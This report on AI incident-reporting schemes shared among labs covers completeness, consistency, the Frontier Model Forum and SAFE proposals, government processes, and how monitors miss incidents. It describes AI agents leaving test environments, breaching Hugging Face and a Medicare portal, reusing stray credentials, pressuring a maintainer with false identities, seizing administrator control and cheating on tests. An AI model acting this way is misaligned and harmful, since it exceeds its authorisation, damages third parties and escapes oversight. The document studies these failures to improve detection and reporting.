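# Completeness and consistency of incident reports in a reporting scheme shared by AI labs

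## What a shared reporting scheme is and how its records fall short

In a cross-lab incident reporting scheme, several AI developers, known as labs, report failures and close calls to a common pool under shared rules. The labs are the scheme's members. A host, either an industry body or a public agency, receives, stores and analyses the reports. Aviation and nuclear power have long had such pools, but Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, still found no wide-scale reporting of AI incidents.

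The pool's records are incomplete when members fail to notice an incident, decide that it does not count, or keep it to themselves. They are inconsistent when members describe similar events so differently that nobody can compare them. Both faults limit what anyone can learn from the pool, and neither is easy to see from inside it.

### Why labs would pool their reports

Known serious failures are rare at any single lab. By about the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which a model reached the internet from a test environment and entered another organisation's systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Four cases are too few for a company to learn which safeguards tend to fail, or under what conditions.

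Suppose, for illustration, that a certain kind of failure occurs at random at each lab, once every two years on average. The chance that a given lab sees it at least twice in one year, and so has reason to suspect a pattern, is about 9 per cent. If six labs pooled every case, they would expect three a year, and the chance of at least two in the pool in one year would be about 80 per cent.

Labs do seem to have the same kinds of failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with weak safeguards, and its models compromised the systems of another AI company. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). They learned what to look for because the first incident was publicized, and they would not learn of an unpublicized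 failure this way. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, had already blamed companies' repeated mistakes on the lack of a collective memory.

Each lab does have detailed records of its own incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools, with limited supervision), contrasts developers' failure logs, which are deep but closed to outsiders, with public collections, which are broad, thin and biased. A shared pool ought to offer both breadth and depth. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, expects a body of reports to show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely cause harm. Four cases are too few for a lab to settle that last question.

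### Incidents and near misses

From here on, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operator had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The two can overlap. For example, if an agent leaves its test environment without authorisation but damages nothing, that is an incident, and many people would also call it a near miss.

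Other writers define these terms differently. Wei and Heim count both harm events and near misses as incidents. McGregor explains that in aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", and it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. The aviation term "incident" therefore covers much of what AI writers call a near miss. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the limits an operator has set, whether or not it affects an outsider. A "control near-miss" stops short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

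Because of this difference, two labs could file the same event under different headings while each correctly followed its own rule. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, one agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the maintainer refused and that investigators found no resulting harm. This was a near miss under a definition that depends on harm, but it looks like a full control incident under the American one, because the attempt itself was enough to qualify.

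The shared pool should include near misses because they show weaknesses before those weaknesses cause harm. Near misses are also the easiest events to leave out of the records. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses as part of detecting incidents, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

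### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "incident reporting" loosely to mean sharing among labs, reporting to a government, or building public databases from news, though information moves differently in each.

Sharing among labs is a continuing exchange of information in several directions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body whose six member companies include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stresses that this exchange depends heavily on trust, because participants who fear a penalty or a lawsuit soon stop contributing anything of value. Reporting to a government, by contrast, is a one-way formal notice that a lab sends to an authority once an event meets set criteria, generally because the law requires it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief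 from a research organisation that studies AI policy, gives the example of OpenAI, which notified EU authorities after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EU rules do not require developers to pass the lessons on routinely to the rest of the industry, so a regulator could hold an excellent record of an incident without other labs learning anything from it.

Public databases need no cooperation from the labs. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects press articles and other published accounts and groups those about the same event under one incident number. When McGregor introduced it in 2020, it held a little over 1,000 reports. In September 2026 its front page showed report 7977, filed under incident 1697, about a California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The database covers a very wide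 range of events, most of them far removed from what happens in a lab's test environment.

Such collections also record harms only once they are public, so they miss the subtler failures that companies regularly discover in their own agents, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases built on press coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined incidents involving children, predicts that the databases will under-count slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce a single datable event.

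A shared reporting scheme collects reports from several labs under the same rules, so that somebody can compare them. A government agency can host the scheme, and the scheme can publish part of what it holds. Legal reporting requirements have not yet produced such a collection. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI firms' own announcements, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

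### Completeness and consistency

The completeness of a pool is the share of events within the scheme's scope that members report. If members had 40 such events in a year and reported 10, the pool is 25 per cent complete. Few schemes can calculate this figure, because they would need to know how many events went unreported, and the reports don't show that. Wei and Heim cite one such estimate, from a study which put the share of collisions between animals and commercial aircraft that reached US reporting systems at 91 per cent. AI incidents may be harder to notice, since an agent's stray login may leave only one line in a log, while a bird strike tends to leave a dent or a carcass.

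Completeness differs from coverage, which is the share of relevant organisations and activities that the scheme's rules reach. A lab that never joins lowers coverage but not completeness, because its incidents fall outside the scheme's scope. A scheme that only three of thirty relevant labs have joined could therefore truthfully claim near-perfect completeness if those three report diligently.

A single report's completeness is the share of the needed facts it contains. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October. A report that gave only the date of the tip would be accurate but would leave out the two months in which nobody noticed it, which is perhaps the most useful fact about the case.

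Consistency across the pool is the degree to which different members report, classify and count similar events in the same way, and keep doing so over time. Differences in counting alone can make records inconsistent. Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, found the real form on a live State Department website when the practice copy failed to load, and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. A member could count that as one incident, as 20, or as one for each month. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and other behaviours into four categories, which is a sensible way to explain them to the public but doesn't help decide how many incidents to count. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many among the field's unsolved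 problems. Until a scheme settles this, one member may report 20 incidents and another only 1 for the same amount of trouble.

A report is consistent when its entries mean the same thing as the matching entries in other reports. The European Commission's template for serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it does not formally define them. One lab may enter the day it repaired the system as the "end date", while another enters the day the harm stopped. Both labs have filled in every field, but an analyst who subtracts the start date from the end date gets durations that measure different things.

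Improving either the completeness or the consistency of reports can harm the other. For example, a host that wants more reports may loosen its definitions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that organisations will interpret vague definitions differently. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but its warning is still plausible.

### One incident on its way into the pool

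In a hypothetical case, a member lab leaves an agent running overnight on a software-repair test. The agent needs a missing file, finds a password in an old configuration folder, and uses it to log in to a supplier's server. It downloads the file and finishes the task without breaking anything.

An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. The lab's monitor raises an alarm for traffic to unknown addresses, but the supplier is on the approved list, so the login does not trigger it. An engineer finds the login three weeks later while reading the log for another reason. People also commonly discover incidents in neighbouring fields. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Those were faults in commercial services, so the figure does not carry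 over to agents under test, but it suggests how much a lab would miss if it relied on alarms alone.

The engineer's manager then has to judge whether the event is reportable. The agent used a password that nobody had given it, but the supplier is a partner, the file was harmless, and the scheme's rules (in this invented case) cover only "significant" unauthorised actions. Reasonable people would disagree about whether this event qualifies. Even much larger events can fall below a reporting threshold. According to GovAI, Californian officials said that the breach of Hugging Face did not meet their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

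Suppose the manager decides to report. The draft goes to the legal department, which may hold it back. Hoefer argues that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and that these details would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they would another lab. If the lawyers do release the report, they may cut it down to a statement that an agent "accessed an external resource during testing". Other members can do little with that version because it omits the agent's permissions, the source of the password and the reason the monitor raised no alert.

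The host must still match the report with others. If the supplier told the host about a strange login on the same night, two reports describe one event. If another member's agent used a leftover password on a different server, two reports describe two events of the same kind. Confusing these cases either inflates the count or hides a pattern. The AI Incident Database groups reports by incident number (18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are under number 3), and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) identifies the database's lack of automation as an obstacle to rapid analysis of emerging failures. Merging several collections makes the problem worse. *Wenn KI versagt*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, cautioned that a register that opened with 25,824 records from seven sources may contain several records for a single event.

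### The arithmetic of loss

The share of events that end as usable reports is the product of the shares that survive each step:

usable share = (share noticed) × (share of those judged reportable) × (share of those filed) × (share of those usable)

Each share is calculated only from the events that got through the previous step. The product excludes matching, because poor matching causes a host to miscount the reports it has, not to lose any.

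In an invented example, 100 events fall within the scheme's scope. Members notice 70 of them (a share of 0.7), judge 42 of those reportable (0.6) and file reports on 21 (0.5), of which about 17 are usable (0.8). The pool's completeness is 21 per cent, because 21 of the 100 events produced a report, whether usable or not. None of the four shares looks alarming on its own. The table below, calculated from the same invented shares, shows the effect of improving one step while the others stay the same.

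| Step | Share | Events left of 100 | Usable reports if this share alone rises by 0.1 | Usable reports if this share alone rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.7 | 70 | 19.2 | 24 |
| Judged reportable | 0.6 | 42 | 19.6 | 28 |
| Filed | 0.5 | 21 | 20.2 | 33.6 |
| Usable | 0.8 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 21 |

Improving the weakest step helps most, but the scheme would still lose two in three events even if members filed everything they judged reportable. A perfect report form would raise the number of usable reports only from 17 to 21. Raising all four shares by 0.1 would give about 30 usable reports, nearly as many as perfect filing would.

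The table may overstate the benefit of improving a single step, because it assumes that the later shares stay the same. If a lab improves its monitoring until it notices all 100 events, the 30 it previously missed are likely to be the subtle ones, which staff find easier to dismiss. If staff judge only 0.3 of those 30 reportable, 51 events pass that step instead of 60, and the lab ends up with about 20 usable reports instead of the 24 in the table.

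These losses weaken the case for pooling. The six labs imagined earlier had an average of three failures of a certain kind between them each year, and full reporting gave an 80 per cent chance of seeing at least two. At a yield of 17 per cent, the pool receives about one usable report of that kind every two years. The chance of receiving at least two in a year drops to about 9 per cent, which is about the same as for a single lab that caught all its own failures and never joined a scheme.

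## Which labs take part and what existing schemes collect

At the end of November 2026, AI companies in the United States still mostly decided for themselves how, when and what to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two consequences of this. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month before telling the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked for comment.

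California and the EU have reporting laws, but these incidents may fall below their thresholds. Four other arrangements could collect such reports. Only one, an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, is running. The other three are a draft by an industry alliance, a process the White House is designing, and a pilot that Singapore's prime minister has proposed. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven points, including who submits and receives reports, which incidents count, who enforces the duty to report, and what follows a report. The four arrangements differ on most of these points, but none yet has an enforceable reporting rule.

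### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

All member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. As of May 2026, the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum hosts the exchange. It spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It also tried a simpler arrangement, alerting researchers at other firms when Anthropic published jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or OpenAI published threat reports.

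The agreement covers three categories of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as follows:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses and exploitable flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples are jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning and other attempts to bypass safeguards.
- Threats are threats of unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them. The examples are potential attackers, their methods and the technical signs of an attack.
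- Capabilities of concern are capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples relate to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks and "model autonomy".

Misbehavior by a member's own model does not clearly fall within any of the Forum's categories. From OpenAI's side, the closest fit for the Hugging Face breach is "capabilities of concern", since a successful break-in is good evidence that a model can carry out cyberattacks and act on its own. The breach could also be a "vulnerability" if a tendency to leave the test environment counts as a weakness in the model's safety, but all the Forum's examples involve somebody trying to defeat a model's safeguards from outside. It was not a "threat" in the Forum's sense, because that category covers attacks on models, and in this case the models carried out the attack.

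However, a member can disclose a model's capability without disclosing the incident in which the model used it. For example, OpenAI could tell the other members that its agents can escape a certain kind of test environment without mentioning the victim, the date or how long its staff took to notice. The agreement therefore allows members to share such incidents but doesn't clearly call for it. Sharing is also voluntary, so a member that withheld an incident wouldn't break any rule.

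The Frontier Model Forum doesn't present the agreement as an incident reporting scheme. In slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026, it stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". In a brief from the same week, it argues that near misses and less serious events generally belong in voluntary sharing channels, because a legal duty to report them would overwhelm regulators with weak signals. By that reasoning, near misses would fit naturally in the Forum's own channel, but none of the channel's three categories mentions them.

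Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum designed it to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public descriptions mention no deadlines and no routine process for passing reports on to others, though the Forum has used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets on prompts that could have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology or cybersecurity.

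The Frontier Model Forum has disclosed little about how much members use the channel. Its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The May brief adds that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items shared, the number of firms that contributed or an example of a safeguard that a firm changed as a result. The Forum may have good reasons to keep details secret, but it could publish both counts without revealing any jailbreaks. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether many members use the channel or a single firm does most of the sharing. Both documents predate the summer of 2026, so they can't show whether OpenAI used the channel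 to warn other members after the Hugging Face breach.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would ask for the kind of report that the Forum's categories may or may not cover. It is a proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chip maker Nvidia announced on 27 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach became public. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs the alliance and published the draft on 4 August. According to its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the drafters came from members including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and Hugging Face, a victim of the best-known incident.

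According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also have to report "certain near misses", but not all of them.

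The draft rules out a common excuse when it states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." If an agent attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of a simulation, the lab could offer that as an explanation but would still have to report the attack. This should help consistency, because two labs could disagree at length about what an agent believed but can usually establish from logs which server it entered.

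Some recent incidents would still be hard to classify. Anthropic's model submitted incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If the public could use both channels, it is unclear whether either model accessed a system "without authorization". The operator had not authorised the action, but the website's owner lets anyone fill in the form. Neither incident obviously breached confidential information. A member could reasonably decide that SAFE did not require it to report either incident.

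For the events it covers, SAFE would require members to preserve the prompts, the agent's traces (records of its steps), its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. In the earlier example of the overnight agent, the lawyers removed these details from the report. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and it can observe everything the agent does. The comparison is useful as long as the harness records everything, which depends on what each lab chooses to log.

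Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential initial report within four business days. A preliminary factual report for the public would follow within 30 days, and an update on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of data.

Reporting in stages answers one of the Frontier Model Forum's objections to reporting deadlines, that a short deadline produces unreliable reports if it assumes the lab has already found the root cause. A lab can usually report what it knows so far within four days. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first. The public report is a weaker commitment, because members would publish it only "when appropriate" and subject to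 security, legal and investigative constraints. A cautious legal department could find one of those constraints in almost any case.

SAFE would analyse the confidential reports for recurring failures and make recommendations based on what it found. The Linux Foundation suggests that these could include tests, detection rules and model configurations for other organisations to reuse. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers", and no single company or part of the industry would control the findings. The draft offers no formal safe harbour to companies that report.

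All of this depends on SAFE being adopted. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, and there appears to have been no announcement of its adoption since. When the software company GitLab joined the alliance in October, its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) explained why without mentioning SAFE. An Nvidia vice president told Axios in August that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia sponsors the project, and people seldom object strongly to rules that do not yet bind them.

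### Washington's process and Singapore's pilot

At the end of September 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hoefer reports that in October it told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force is not a regulator and did not specify a penalty.

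*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. The task force also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to design a process for labs to report incidents to the government. Labs would give early warnings and regular notices of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account carried in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The account did not define the items on this broad list or specify who in government would hold the reports, how confidential they would be, or whether other labs would learn from them.

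The next day, three federal agencies published the voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident", along with channels for reporting such incidents and near misses to them. Its scope is narrower. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, its action is not primarily a control incident. The guidance does cover unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments, so the false police tip fits it better than it fits SAFE's list.

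A lab has to know what caused an event before it can tell which channel the event belongs in. A jailbreak belongs in the Forum's exchange and on the White House's list but falls outside the agencies' definition. An agent that leaves its test environment on its own initiative meets the agencies' definition if the action is significant, but fits the Forum's categories poorly. If an agent reads a web page and then breaks into a server, the lab cannot tell which kind of event it has until someone has read the logs and checked the page for hidden instructions.

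The latest public account of Michael's work is CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It reports that at a meeting on 12 November he described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. This suggests the standards were not finished.

Accounts of the same meeting disagree about who would benefit from a proposed relaxation of legal liability. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, describes 12 months of limited liability meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents (*توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). Geller describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks (*White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*). The relief Geller describes would help the victim of a rogue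 agent but would give the lab that built the agent no new reason to report the incident.

Singapore's proposal is at an even earlier stage. On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small pilot at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that participants would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Wong wanted to include near misses. He also pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers, although the governments and businesses that use the models see serious failures too.

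The pilot would therefore include reporters that an exchange among labs lacks. It has no named members, host or deadlines, and apparently has not started. But Wong's plan to start with categories is sensible, because countries can agree on those before they trust each other with incident details.

### The membership lists side by side

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the nearly 40 companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. A week later, SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that membership had passed 120 organisations. Amazon had joined by September, according to @IT's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み*. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that Google,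 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were still absent in October.

The table compares the two lists with the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls and audits. Michael is most likely to start with these signatories, although the accord is not a reporting scheme.

| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Open Secure AI Alliance | White House accord |
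|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Through its owner, SpaceX | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese developers | None | None named in these accounts | None |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. The alliance's draft rules cover such incidents, but none of the four labs is a member. They all belong to the Forum, whose agreement does not clearly cover them.

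The reasons for their absence are unclear. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter from which the alliance grew. When asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of applicants, but he did not say whether OpenAI was one of them. He also cited the number of participants as evidence that the alliance was more than symbolic. A hundred software vendors that use agents are useful members, but they can report little about what happens when a frontier lab tests an unreleased model.

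The absent labs may also be planning a body of their own. In September, the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) summarised a report in The Information about plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for an independent standards body that would open by early 2027. It would mainly set practical standards for the three companies' public safety commitments. The summary doesn't mention collecting incident reports, but the body could easily add that, which would give its founders less reason to join SAFE.

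Chinese developers are further from any of these pools. Weatherford said there were some companies and organisations "that you may not want to be part of this", though he did not name China. China divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no central body for AI safety. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, but that neither government gets the necessary information from its own companies. Without that information, the channel does little for now to bring Chinese labs' incidents into a wider pool.

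### What a pool loses when a large lab stays out

Coverage depends on how much of the relevant activity takes place inside the scheme, which can be unclear from the number of members. The six imaginary labs from the earlier example averaged three failures of a certain kind a year between them, and a pool that received every report had an 80 per cent chance of receiving at least two in a year. If the labs split evenly between two rival pools, each pool would receive an average of 1.5 reports a year, and its chance of receiving at least two would fall to about 44 per cent.

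An even split is a generous assumption, because labs differ greatly in size. If three labs that run 80 per cent of the agents stay out, and failures occur in proportion to activity, the remaining three would together file an average of 0.6 reports a year, with a 12 per cent chance of at least two, even if they reported everything. That is barely better than the 9 per cent chance for a single average lab.

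The missing reports would probably also differ in kind from those submitted. Labs that train the most capable models are likely to see new failures first. If those labs don't take part, the participating labs may learn of a failure only when their own models become as capable, possibly months after the labs outside the scheme found it.

Victims can report some of what goes unreported when a lab is not a member. Hugging Face belongs to the alliance, so under SAFE it could have reported the break-in even though OpenAI is not a member. It could have described what the intruders did on its servers, but OpenAI held the information about the prompts, the agents' permissions and why its monitoring did not stop them. OpenAI voluntarily published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, but a pool cannot rely on every non-member lab to do the same.

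Companies that run other developers' models can also report incidents. During the attack, Hugging Face defended itself with an openly available Chinese model because the safety filters on American models interfered. If that model had misbehaved, an alliance member could have reported it without any Chinese lab joining. This works only for released models, and most of the breakouts that prompted these schemes happened during testing.

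When a lab reports only to a rival pool, the information is recorded, but confidentiality keeps it in that pool. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum and the alliance, but the Forum restricted its exchange to members and limited how they may use what they receive, so Microsoft presumably could not pass an OpenAI report on to SAFE. If Microsoft described one of its own incidents to the Forum as a capability and to SAFE as unauthorised access, anyone who added the two pools together would count it twice.

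### One pool or several

The Forum argues for narrow schemes. A scheme that covers a few well-defined risks can put the people who build the safeguards in direct contact, and they have a reason to keep contributing because they get something useful back. If the mandate is vague, members send too many unimportant reports, and the important ones don't reach the people who need them. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining an exchange might trigger a legal duty to report, which is a reason to keep learning and enforcement separate. Some information, such as a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, is also too dangerous to share with more than a hundred organisations.

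Recent experience with software vulnerabilities supports the worry about the volume of reports. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, say in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that their security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70 as AI tools improved. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", partly because different researchers were using the same tools to find the same flaws. If reports of vulnerabilities and rogue agents were pooled, reviewers could miss a handful of serious incidents among thousands of routine bugs.

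The duplicate reports also support having a single pool, since somebody has to recognise that two reports describe the same flaw. The industry responded by announcing at least five separate initiatives within about two months, and the US government started its own clearinghouse. If incident reporting is split up in the same way, each host will hold only some of the cases and will not know how many it is missing.

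A single pool would also make it easier to compare labs fairly. McGregor told Basu, in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, that without good government statistics the public will blame even the most responsible company for harm the least responsible one causes. He argued that people trust aviation more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Responsible labs would therefore benefit from a common count, though nobody yet publishes a measure of AI agent use comparable to miles flown.

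The strongest arguments for separate schemes concern sensitive details and trust, while the strongest for a single pool concern counting incidents and recognising patterns. Separate hosts could keep the details to themselves but agree on common categories and a shared reference number for each event, so that each event is counted only once across all the schemes. The Forum has said that it wants its channel to work with other schemes where appropriate, and common categories are the first step in Wong's proposal. This arrangement would still miss incidents at any lab that reported to none of the hosts.

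## Incidents that a lab does not notice or record

A lab that intends to report every incident can still leave out most of them, because it can report only those its staff have found. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of incidents involving their agents and of how the labs found out about them. Evidence of several of these incidents had been in the labs' records for weeks or months.

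### How an agent's action becomes a report

Before a lab can report an incident, the agent's action has to leave a log entry, and a monitor or a person has to flag it. Somebody then has to decide whether the flag matters, a step security teams call triage. Finally, the staff who file reports have to learn of the incident.

An agent's action may leave no useful log entry if the lab doesn't record what the agent does with a particular tool. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional security monitoring, which covers networks, devices and user accounts, may miss unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A log can also record an action without showing which agent took it. For example, many of OpenAI's test runs used the same login for an internal software store. GovAI recommends that reporting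 rules require more reliable attribution of actions to agents.

Lost logs are a bigger problem for AI than for most software. When an ordinary program fails and the log is lost, an engineer can often run the program again and see the same failure. The workshop's participants pointed out that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so a lab that deletes the log may never be able to reconstruct the incident.

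Sometimes another organisation holds the log. Labs use outside firms to run some tests, and their models also work through cloud providers and customers' applications. Sidhu and colleagues observe that signs of an incident can be spread across several such organisations, none of which sees them all. A contractor who notices something odd may have no obligation to tell the lab, so the workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notification.

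Monitors also miss incidents in systems that keep good logs. The earlier figure of 38.3 per cent for incidents that people reported comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers four years of incidents at a leading provider of these services. Sidhu and colleagues take this figure as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring.

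The figure includes only incidents that a person or a monitor reported. If another 20 went unnoticed for every 100 on record, monitors caught about 51 per cent of the total, not 62. But monitors might have caught some of the other incidents a little later if people hadn't reported them first. Commercial services also have customers who complain when something breaks, whereas an agent in an overnight test has none, so a lab can't rely on people as much to make up for weak monitors.

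More sensitive monitors create more triage work. Anthropic's search of its test records, described below, found six bad runs among 141,006. Suppose a monitor caught 99 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,416 alerts, of which six would be real. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 236 hours, and staff would probably read the alerts less carefully after the first two hundred false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 147 alerts, one in 25 of them real.

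Even when an alert is correct, the person who handles it may not report it further. A researcher who sees an agent cheating on a test may regard the cheating as a flaw in the test and just fix the test. OpenAI admits in its August 2026 technical report that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams. If no team is clearly responsible for a problem, it may not occur to anyone to report it.

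### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report gives the following dates for the best-known incident:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised in the software store. It also saw instances of internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
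- On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents had knocked the store offline, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They shut it down and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.
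- On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

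Hugging Face therefore noticed the break-in first. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents, and disclosed it a day later. That was quick compared with the other cases from 2026, but 55 days had passed since the internal team first saw agents on the internet without permission.

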